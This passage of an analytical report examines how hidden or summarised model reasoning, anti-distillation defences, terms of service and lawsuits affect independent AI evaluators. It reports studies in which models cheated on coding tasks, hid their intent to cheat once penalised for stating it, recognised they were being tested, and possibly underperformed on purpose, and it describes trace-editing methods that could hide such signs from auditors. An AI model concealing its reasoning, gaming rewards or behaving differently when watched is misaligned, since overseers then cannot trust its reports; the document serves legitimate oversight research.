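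Synthetic traces help copiers much more than they help evaluators. A copier needs text that teaches a student model to solve problems, whether or not the original model thought that way. Zhang and colleagues found that synthetic traces sometimes taught better than real ones because they left out the dead ends and changes of mind. Evaluators need the real text, including the dead ends, because it is evidence of what the model did.

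### What evaluators lose

Reasoning traces can reveal why a model behaved as it did, which evaluators can't tell from the answer alone. If a model fails a test of its hacking ability, the trace may show whether it lacked the skill or failed on purpose. If it behaves well, the trace may show that it suspected it was being tested.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers measured how much access to a model's reasoning helps detect cheating. They had one model monitor another that was learning to write programs. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. The study covered particular kinds of cheating in one training setting, so the gap could be smaller or larger elsewhere.

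A summary preserves some of this evidence but can omit details that matter to an evaluator. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini's summaries were typically about a quarter the length of the original reasoning. A summary of a maths solution could easily leave out a passing remark such as "this looks like a test", because the remark has nothing to do with the maths. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) also cites research showing that summaries can introduce false statements and obscure important steps.

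In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini had to find a number k for which the vector ka + b pointed along a certain line. According to the summary, the model will "compute k as a + b", which is wrong, but the final answer uses ka + b correctly. Either the model made a mistake and corrected it, or the summary misreported its reasoning. Only the original trace could show which happened, and OpenAI does not release it. The same uncertainty would be much more serious if the summary concerned a model's plan to deceive someone.

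Evaluators also lose a type of controlled experiment. Suppose an AI agent working on a company's accounts reports its own error, but an earlier message had mentioned that the session was part of a safety test. To find out whether the agent would have reported the error without that message, the evaluator deletes only that message and reruns the final step.

Under preserved thinking, the API rejects the edited conversation or continues without the affected reasoning. If it continues and the agent hides its error, the cause could be the missing message or the missing reasoning. The evaluator can make the comparison fair by dropping the reasoning from both versions, but this tests an agent without its earlier reasoning. The evaluator can instead rerun the whole task from the start many times, with and without the message. This experiment is sound, but it costs more and cannot isolate the decision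 at the final step.

The loss is smaller than it appears, because replaying encrypted reasoning was never ideal. The encrypted text might mention the safety test, in which case deleting the message would leave the idea in the conversation. An evaluator can't check for this without being able to read the reasoning. A clean experiment requires reasoning that the evaluator can read and edit, which only the developer can provide for closed models.

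Some legitimate research also resembles copying. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifier for extraction attempts wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, and that accounts that repeatedly attempt extraction face tighter usage limits. That rate is an average over all customers. It is probably higher for researchers who study how models reason, because they ask models to explain their earlier thinking and ordinary customers seldom do.

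### Which evaluators have read raw reasoning

OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5's reasoning traces before the model's release in August 2025. METR looked in them for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming and found no strong evidence, but the traces showed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and identified METR as the likely tester. METR could take this into account when judging how far to trust the other results.

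Apollo Research had deeper access in a joint study with OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The team trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In the tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

The raw reasoning made this success look less certain. The models often wrote that they might be in a test, and the team found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognizing tests. The team could not have established this from the models' answers.

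Such access was rare. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only ordinary customer access, which for these models provided at best summaries of their reasoning. The arrangements with METR and Apollo covered particular models and gave neither organisation a right to read the reasoning of later ones.

Open-weight models are easier to study because anyone who runs one privately, such as DeepSeek's R1, can read, edit and replay its reasoning. Research on such models can improve methods for interpreting reasoning traces, but it can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra's own traces contain signs that it recognizes a test.

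### Traces altered to spoil copying

A company could show customers a version of its model's reasoning that makes poor training data, instead of hiding the reasoning. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this while the model writes. The method estimates how much each possible next token would harm a student model trained on it. It then multiplies the token's probability by e^(λh), where h is the estimated harm and λ sets the strength of the defence, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

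Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and λh is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The second token's weight rises from 0.5 to 1.36, so its probability becomes 73%. The model now usually picks the token that is worse for a copier. Shifts like this accumulate over thousands of tokens.

The defence also makes the protected model less accurate. According to Libon and colleagues, the defence can reduce a student model's accuracy by about 40% if the company accepts a 20% loss in its own model's accuracy, which few paying customers would tolerate. They also found that a simple clean-up of the collected traces, with no further requests to the model, restored a significant part of the student's accuracy. Hartman and colleagues show that a clean-up is possible because the altered traces can contain obvious nonsense, such as "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber".

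Hartman and colleagues designed their own method, TARS, to be harder to notice. It deletes sentences from the trace before anyone sees it, without changing the model's reasoning or answer. TARS uses the model's internal workings to find the sentences that later parts of the reasoning refer back to most. It first removes those that express doubt, make plans or check earlier work, because they shape the reasoning without containing facts or calculations. Student models trained on the edited traces learned less, although the traces still read naturally.

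Both methods would cause trouble for an auditor, but for different reasons. With antidistillation sampling, the model itself writes the altered text and continues from it, so the auditor sees a true record of reasoning that the company has disturbed. If customers get the same disturbed model, this is a fair test of the product, but the auditor may learn little about the version the company uses internally.

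With TARS, the auditor sees an edited record of the model's reasoning. Suppose a model writes that the applicant's bank looks invented, so this may be a test and it should be careful. It then calculates whether the applicant can afford the loan. TARS could delete the suspicion and the plan to be careful but leave the calculation. An auditor would most want to read the deleted sentences, and the method aims to leave no sign that they are missing. The absence of such sentences from a trace would therefore not be evidence of good intentions.

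Some of the alterations that companies use already raise similar doubts. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that the API silently added false tool descriptions to some sessions to mislead copiers. In June 2026 Anthropic announced invisible safeguards against using Claude Fable 5 to develop competing models. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that these would "limit effectiveness" by methods such as changing the prompt or steering the model's internal signals. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said that its safeguards against distillation, by contrast, would be visible to users.

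Both measures mean that an evaluator could receive a response from a system that differs from the one it thinks it is testing, though neither deletes sentences from a trace. A company that alters traces would have to tell auditors when it does so and give them the originals. Even then, an auditor who could not verify the originals would be relying on the company's word.

A watermark is easier to reconcile with auditing. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) studied how to rewrite traces to make them less useful for training, and how to embed a watermark in them that the owner can later verify. The watermark need not remove any of the model's doubts or plans. It cannot prevent copying, but it may help the owner prove it. An auditor would still want the original trace wherever the exact wording matters.

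### Are the traces worth reading?

A company could object that evaluators lose little, because reasoning traces don't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Anthropic researchers found good evidence of this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint suggesting a particular answer. When a model switched to that answer, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

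This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a clean trace as proof of good behaviour, but less of one for someone looking for bad behaviour. If each relevant trace has an independent 25% chance of containing an admission, an evaluator who reads ten has a 94% chance of finding at least one. The calculation fails if the model systematically conceals a particular motive, so evaluators still need other tests.

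The hints in that experiment were also easy to use without thinking. METR later tried more complicated hints, which a model could exploit only by working something out, and the traces almost always revealed what the model was doing. Long, difficult tasks, which could cause the most damage, are more likely to require this kind of written reasoning. O'Shei reports from practical experience that the trace often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

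The unreliability of reasoning traces is also a reason to let more people examine them. Chen and colleagues needed Claude's raw reasoning to measure how often it concealed its use of hints. If a later model became better at concealing its motives, outsiders with only summaries would find the change very hard to detect.

A better argument for keeping raw reasoning from the general public is that, if every customer could read it, a company would be tempted to train the model to write reasoning that looks harmless. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, the model learned to leave out the intention and continued to cheat. Hiding the reasoning from customers reduces the pressure to make it look harmless and may keep it more informative. But this does not justify withholding it from a small number of evaluators who have agreed not to publish or train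 on it, since they want to see the reasoning unaltered.

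## Account checks, contract terms and lawsuits

When a company hides a model's reasoning, people can still collect the model's ordinary answers in bulk. AI companies therefore also look for customers who are copying their models and close those accounts. Their terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. Auditors open accounts under the same terms, and their requests can look much like those of someone copying a model.

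### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying from Claude. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, politically safe rewordings |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
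| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

DeepSeek had Claude mark answers against a scoring guide. A developer can use such marks to reward a student model for good answers, so the student learns from Claude's judgement without training on anything Claude wrote. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

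Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies copying Claude went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

OpenAI's case was smaller. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July. It saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and the campaign had grown to 15,000 users by the time OpenAI stopped it on 28 July. Google has described a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against Gemini. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation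 attacks that clone their AI models*, Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

### Who was behind them

Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence. It relied on network addresses and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with its published product plans, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors. The announcement describes this evidence but does not reproduce it. OpenAI disclosed even less. It attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson found no technical evidence for this in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons".

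On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named, and listed the American models they said each had copied from. Moonshot alone had used 18, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they gave no direct evidence of state direction. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day as lacking factual and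 legal grounds, and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

The best evidence independent of the American companies and agencies came in November, when Reuters published *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026). Its journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found Chinese organisations using the output of leading American models to train their own in increasingly sophisticated ways. Such documents can show that the practice is common, but not who controlled a particular account in February or July.

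American companies copy too. Asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Elon Musk answered "Partly", as Interconnects recounts.

### How much the copying helped

CNAS, a think tank, argues that the companies that paid for copying on this scale must have thought it worthwhile, because it would otherwise be "a remarkable strategic error" for skilled firms in a fiercely competitive market. It cites an estimate that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek is thought to have fine-tuned its R1 model on 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples, and CNAS concludes that even a third of the tokens in the exchanges would be larger by "orders of magnitude".

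A third of the total would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the size of R1's fine-tuning set. The comparison also makes the argument look stronger than it is for DeepSeek, which accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, DeepSeek took between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens from Claude, less than that set contains. Sokhansanj similarly points out that DeepSeek copied far less from Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did, yet its models are among China's strongest. Copying may still have been important to DeepSeek, because Anthropic could count only what it detected on Claude, and the US agencies say DeepSeek also drew on GPT, Gemini and Grok.

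A direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS explains that outsiders can't do this because they would need the company's starting model and private training data, together with copied answers scattered across several American providers, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles, as one would expect either if their developers had copied the skills that are easiest to extract or if they had put their money into the most useful skills.

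### What detection systems look for

A company can examine what a customer asks, who the customer appears to be, where the requests come from and how the customer behaves over time. CNAS calls these prompt, identity, network and behavioural signals. According to SecureWorld, the US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately rather than gradually, and for groups of accounts whose timing and behaviour match.

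The loan audit described earlier would set off several of these alarms, because the auditor opens a new account and immediately sends 7,700 nearly identical prompts on one narrow task. Copiers repeat prompts to collect many examples of the same skill, whereas the auditor does so because changing anything besides the name would spoil the comparison. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that copiers ask models to grade answers and explain in full how they evaluate them, including how they spot errors and weigh different factors. Anyone auditing a model that marks essays or ranks job applicants would want to ask for the same explanation.

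An honest auditor may even stand out more than a professional copier. The 4,000 users that OpenAI observed on 24 and 25 July sent an average of four suspicious prompts each. In Anthropic's figures, fraudulent accounts average about 670 exchanges each, although Moonshot, which used only hundreds of accounts, must have averaged several thousand. An auditor who sends all 7,700 requests from one account sends more than ten times Anthropic's overall average. Copiers spread their requests over many accounts to avoid standing out, but an auditor who did the same would look like part of a coordinated network.

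Total volume does not separate the two groups either, because a small amount of well-chosen data can be valuable. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions and had a Google model answer each one with its reasoning, which Google still displayed at the time. They selected 1,000 examples that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted, and used them to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Its score on a 30-question mathematics exam rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, which is one more correct answer.

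| Activity | Requests |
|---|---|
| Copying that starts from s1's 1,000 chosen questions | 1,000 |
| Loan audit | 7,700 |
| Suspicious prompts to OpenAI, 24–25 July | 16,000 |
| Test for an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| s1's original collection | 59,000 |
| Google's reported campaign | Over 100,000 |
| DeepSeek's requests to Claude | Over 150,000 |
| Loan audit repeated for 20 pairs of groups | 154,000 |

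The s1 team needed the larger collection to find its 1,000 best examples, so its own requests would have been fairly conspicuous. But it published the questions, and anyone can now put the same 1,000 to another model, as the team itself did with DeepSeek's R1. The student model was already capable, and the traces probably helped it use knowledge it had. A developer who wants to transfer broad skills in coding or tool use needs far more examples. Even so, any threshold low enough to stop a repeat of s1 would also stop most statistical audits.

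Mistakes are also hard to avoid because copiers are rare. Suppose 5,000 of a company's 10 million accounts belong to copiers. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 4,750 copiers and about 10,000 innocent customers. About two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be innocent, and auditors would be heavily overrepresented among those because they behave so much like copiers.

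### What happens to a flagged account

A company can close a suspicious account, but the copier then knows to open another. The US agencies therefore recommend a response that SecureWorld describes as deliberately giving suspects worse answers, with shallower reasoning or a different style, without telling them. The agencies want companies to treat safety researchers and outside evaluators differently and inform them of any change. This exception is sensible, but it protects only researchers whom the company can recognise.

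An auditor who is switched to a weaker model without being told could publish a false result. Suppose the loan auditor sends all the applications under one group's names first, and the company weakens the model halfway through. If the weaker model refuses more loans, the second group will appear to suffer discrimination. Sending the names in random order removes this error, but the overall refusal rate still describes a model that ordinary customers never use. According to the agencies, the large copying operations already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so an auditor who trusts the answers may be easier to fool than the intended targets.

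Anthropic also tightened identity checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes copiers used most often to set up fraudulent accounts. Stricter checks are reasonable if discounted or less restricted access attracts impostors. A university laboratory can usually prove its identity, but a student, a freelance journalist or a researcher at a small charity will find this harder.

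Identity checks could matter more as companies exchange information about suspected copiers. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. Such sharing makes sense against copiers who split their requests among several providers. But an auditor whom one company mistakes for a copier could lose access to several models at once, and would have to persuade each company separately to restore it.

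### What the terms forbid

Almost every large provider bans using its model's answers to build a competitor. The table summarises the most relevant terms as of 2025.

| Company | Training | Other clauses that could catch an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No using output to develop competing models | No automated extraction from ChatGPT, bypassing of safety measures or reverse engineering |
| Anthropic | No training of competing models | No reverse engineering; no scraping of the consumer service |
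| Google (Gemini API) | No developing of competing models | No attempts to extract or replicate any component, including the underlying data |
| X | No training of foundation models on posts | No scraping without written consent |
| Reddit | No training on users' posts without permission | No automated collection without permission |

The ban on competing models is usually the least troublesome term for auditors, since they do not want to sell a chatbot. It can still matter when they train a small classifier on a model's answers, as they often do, for example to sort thousands of responses into refusals and agreements. OpenAI's business terms expressly allowed customers to build classifiers from its output, provided they did not distribute them. A refusal classifier arguably does not compete with OpenAI anyway, but an auditor who relied on this exception could not publish the classifier for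 others to check.

The clauses on automated access and safety measures are a greater obstacle. An auditor can send automated requests through the API, but the public uses ChatGPT's website and app, where the instructions and filters may differ. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, an auditor testing the public version at scale must either get OpenAI's permission or enter the prompts by hand. Testing whether a model's safeguards can be defeated requires trying to defeat them, which the ban on bypassing safety measures prohibits as worded. A broad reading of "reverse engineering" could also include estimating a model's width from its log probabilities, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI's permission.

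X goes further than the others by specifying damages. In November 2024 it introduced damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who breaches its terms by collecting more than a million posts in 24 hours. A sample of 20,000 images, such as the one CCDH drew from Grok's output, would fall far below that threshold, but scraping even a small sample without consent would breach the terms.

Companies have enforced these clauses selectively. Interconnects writes that the ban on competing models has largely gone unenforced, and that only one prominent case came to mind of a company losing access before the recent action against Chinese developers. Toner told the Senate that academics commonly distil models from the major companies in their research. The companies' tolerance is some comfort to researchers, but they depend on it and cannot know when it will end.

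There are several documented bans and warnings:

- Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers in August 2021. They ran Ad Observatory, which collected political advertisements through a browser extension that volunteers installed. Facebook cited a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, but an official there replied that the agreement did not prevent research in the public interest.
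- Midjourney, a company that sells an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen more than once around the end of 2023 while he was testing whether it reproduced images from films.
- OpenAI sent warnings in September 2024 to people who asked o1-preview about its hidden reasoning, as Ars Technica reported. One recipient was Marco Figueroa, who ran a programme at Mozilla that pays people to find flaws in AI models.

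In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaching its terms. Anthropic told *Wired* that OpenAI could still use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A company can therefore allow evaluation while blocking other uses when it knows the customer and wants to, but an outside critic has less bargaining power than OpenAI.

These cases show that companies ban researchers, but not how often. Companies do not publish how many researchers they suspend, and a researcher who abandons a study after reading the terms leaves no record.

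### When platforms sue

X's lawsuit against CCDH is the clearest example of a platform using its terms against a critic. X sued the campaign group in July 2023 after it published reports on hateful posts. X alleged that CCDH had scraped posts in breach of X's terms and used another organisation's login to reach data held by Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media. X said advertisers had left after reading the reports, costing it tens of millions of dollars, and demanded compensation.

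Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. He found that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech, and applied a California law that lets courts reject such suits early. X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. The judge would not let X recover the same kind of damages by calling the claim a breach of contract. The computer fraud claim failed because X had not alleged the kind of technological harm that law covers. X appealed.

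The decision does not give researchers general permission to scrape. CCDH won largely because of the damages X sought. A platform that sought only the cost of serving the scraper's requests, or an order to stop, would have a less obvious free-speech problem. The case also took eight months to decide, during which CCDH had to pay lawyers and prepare for a possibly ruinous loss. A smaller organisation facing the same suit might have withdrawn its report.

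X sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells public web data, but Judge William Alsup dismissed the suit in May 2024. X's users own their posts, and X has only a licence to use them. The judge held that X could not use contract and other state laws to create its own version of copyright over material it did not own, and warned that such control could produce "information monopolies". He later allowed X to bring claims that scraping had burdened its servers. The distinction between controlling posts and protecting servers is useful to researchers, because collecting modest amounts of data at well-spaced intervals places little burden on servers.

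In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But hiQ had also accepted LinkedIn's user agreement, and it later lost on that point and agreed to a $500,000 judgment. In *Meta v. Bright Data*, Judge Edward Chen ruled in January 2024 that Meta's terms did not cover collecting public data while logged out. Meta has since rewritten its terms to forbid automated collection even by people who are logged out. It is doubtful that a company can bind people who never agreed to its terms, but a researcher with a personal Facebook account has agreed to them.

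A login requirement therefore has legal as well as technical consequences. If Reddit shows its communities only to people who log in, every reader must first accept its user agreement, and the rulings that protect the collection of openly available pages will be much less help to people who collect its data.

Reddit has sued AI companies and the firms that supply them with data. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had broken Reddit's terms and visited the site more than 100,000 times after saying it had stopped. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity and three data companies, including SerpApi, over posts they allegedly took from Google's search results. Reddit had planted a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and reported that the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. SerpApi responded with the antitrust counterclaims mentioned earlier.

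The October suit could affect researchers more than an ordinary contract dispute would. Reddit relies on the part of US copyright law that forbids getting round technical protections, and argues that Google's defences against automated searches are such a protection. On that theory, someone who never opened a Reddit account could still be liable for evading a block on automated access to public posts. Copying for research is often fair use, but courts may not accept that as a defence to getting round the protection.

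### Is distillation theft?

Sokhansanj explains that US law does not readily treat distillation as theft, though officials and companies often call it that. A copier never obtains the model's weights or code, so a claim of theft depends on whether the company owns the model's answers. Copyright requires a human author, which an AI model's answers usually lack. Patents cover particular inventions, and a copier can train on answers without using any patented method.

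Trade secret law is a closer match because AI companies keep their models secret. But it protects only information that the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. The best precedent for the companies is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass scraping of insurance quotes that were individually public. That case involved a proprietary database and copied software code, and Sokhansanj doubts that the ruling extends to distillation.

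He added in July 2026 that the position would be different if copiers could obtain full non-public reasoning, but that there was no evidence they had. OpenAI provided some evidence two months later, when it disclosed that users had extracted reasoning in July that it had encrypted and kept from every customer. A trade secret claim over that text would be much more plausible than one over ordinary answers, though a court would still have to decide whether the reasoning a model generates while answering a customer's question qualifies as the company's secret.

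Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim, since the terms plainly forbid training a competitor, but a company must still find the customer behind a false name, prove its losses and enforce a judgment, possibly in China. Many such restrictions may also be unenforceable because the companies hold few rights in what their models write, as the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. Judge Alsup's reasoning in the Bright Data case supports the same conclusion, because an AI company that uses a contract to control the copying of uncopyrighted answers is also creating a private substitute for copyright.

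Computer fraud is the strongest legal theory against the distillation campaigns of 2026. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to see information does not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Violating a contract term that bans training a competitor is therefore generally not enough. But if a company closes a copier's account and the copier returns under a false name, the copier may be getting round a real barrier. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* also considers unauthorised access a more direct fit than trade secrets, but acknowledges that indictments of people in China would be hard to enforce.

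The same reasoning partly protects auditors. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious accounts on job websites to test for discrimination, and a federal judge held that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not be a crime under the act. An auditor who opens an account under an invented name may therefore risk a ban or a contract claim, but probably not prosecution. If the company closes the account and the auditor opens another to finish the study, this begins to resemble the conduct that Sokhansanj considers most likely to be illegal.

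### What Washington has done

In a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 known as NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* lists the commitments that followed. The government will tell AI companies what it knows about the campaigns, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible.

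NSTM-4 contains no exemption for research, but it does not need one as a criminal law would, because these commitments impose no duties or penalties on researchers. Kratsios also described legitimate distillation as a vital part of creating open models. The memorandum's main effect on auditors is likely to be indirect, through the detection methods and information sharing it encourages.

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have more direct consequences. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. It would require the government to identify foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks" and publish their names for up to five years. Officials would have to consider adding these organisations to the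 Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations, and the president could freeze their U.S. property.

The bill defines an attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The person must also have bypassed an access control, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken a term that specifically forbids training on the model's output. An audit that doesn't train a model falls outside this definition. But officials could infer the purpose of the requests from the same signs that make an audit look like copying: their volume, structure, pattern and timing, their concentration on particular capabilities, and the use of several accounts.

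The bill has no separate exemption for research. It excludes only training that complies with the company's terms, falls within an exception the company permits, or has the company's express authorisation. A non-binding passage calls such authorised training "a legitimate research method". Each company can therefore decide which research is lawful. Anthropic or OpenAI could protect academics by adding a research exception to its terms, and could later withdraw that protection.

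American researchers would not face these sanctions, because the bill applies only to foreign persons. But a foreign person from any country, not just China or Russia, counts as an "entity of concern" if they carry out an extraction attack. A laboratory in Berlin that trained a small model on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms could therefore meet the definition, even if it did so to study how bias passes from one model to another. The sanctions are optional, and the government would be unlikely to pursue such a case. But the bill does not rule it out, and it contains no procedure of its own for a researcher to contest being put on the public list.

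The House committee's supporters can reasonably reply that a broad research exemption would be easy to abuse. Chinese AI companies employ researchers and publish papers, so any of these companies could describe a copying campaign as a study. A narrower exemption could cover people who analyse a model's answers, publish their methods and do not release a model trained on those answers. It would exclude the campaigns of 2026 and still protect most audits.

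*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October 2026, the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. If it does, researchers who have never distilled anything could be harmed, because many of the open-weight models that outsiders can examine in full come from the companies the agencies named. Interconnects warns that legal uncertainty around those models would hurt Western academics and small companies more than the Chinese developers. Restrictions on using or hosting the models would take away some of the few capable ones whose weights, log probabilities and reasoning an independent evaluator can read without asking the developer.

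## Secret training sets and attempts to examine them

Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, but not the text they were trained on. Few large developers release their training sets. Outsiders have tried to find out what the sets contain by studying how models behave, using disclosure laws, and filing lawsuits.

### Why companies keep them secret

xAI gave the commercial reason when it sued California over a disclosure law, calling its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Developers run many experiments to decide which sources to use, in what proportions and how to clean them. A competitor who knew the results could skip much of that work.

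Disclosure also gives evidence to people who sue. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first LLaMA models listed Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site, among its training data. Book authors cited the paper when they sued Meta that July. Meta's paper on Llama 2 came out the same month and described only "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". Meta had probably written it before the suit, but other developers could see that the earlier disclosure had been used against Meta in court.

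Licences are a third obstacle, because a developer that pays for a newspaper's archive usually has no right to republish it. This is a good reason to withhold the training set, but a weaker reason to withhold the names of the archives in it, since publishers often announce these deals themselves.

### What outsiders want to find

Authors and publishers want to know whether a developer copied their work. Others want to know whether a model learned from their personal data, but have had little success finding out. Researchers at UCLA and USC sent formal data requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and none of the replies addressed their question about training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. Child protection groups look for images of abuse in training sets, and researchers who study bias want to know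 how much of the training text comes from each language, country and kind of source.

Evaluators need to know whether test questions leaked into training, because a model may simply remember the answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, but a fifth of the questions were in its training set and it gets all of those right. Its score will be (0.2 × 100%) + (0.8 × 60%), or 68%, and evaluators can't tell from the score alone that the leak added eight points.

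### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Training raises the probability a model gives to the text it learns from. A membership inference test uses this to guess whether a particular text was in the training set. The best-known version for language models is Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, based on a simple hypothesis. New text usually contains a few words that the model considers very unlikely, and text from the training set contains fewer of them. The score is therefore the mean log probability of the least likely k% of tokens:

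Min-K% Prob(x) = (1 ÷ E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only those least likely tokens, and E is the number of them. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 and found that 20 worked best.

If each of the ten words in the invented sentence "The heron stole my sandwich outside the Lisbon tax office" is one token, then with k at 20, only the two least likely tokens count.

| Token | Before training on the sentence | After training on it |
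|---|---|---|
| heron | 0.001 (log −6.91) | 0.004 (log −5.52) |
| Lisbon | 0.002 (log −6.21) | 0.02 (log −3.91) |
| tax | 0.01 (log −4.61) | 0.01 (log −4.61) |
| Each of the other seven | 0.02 or more | 0.02 or more |

Before training, the two lowest values belong to "heron" and "Lisbon", and the score is (−6.91 − 6.21) ÷ 2 = −6.56. After training, they belong to "heron" and "tax", and the score is −5.06. A tester who set the cut-off at −6 would classify both cases correctly. But a cliché that was never in the training data can score above the cut-off, and a list of rare names that appeared there once can score below it.

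Shi and colleagues evaluated the test on 394 Wikipedia articles about events before 2017, which were probably in the models' training data, and 394 about events from 2023 onwards, which could not have been. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best older method.

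The team also ran the test on GPT-3 with 100 books from Books3, and the test flagged more than half the excerpts from nearly 90 of them. The team had set the cut-off using books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and books first published in 2023. An ordinary old book might therefore resemble the memorised books more than the new ones, whether or not GPT-3 had trained on it.

### Why the early results were too good

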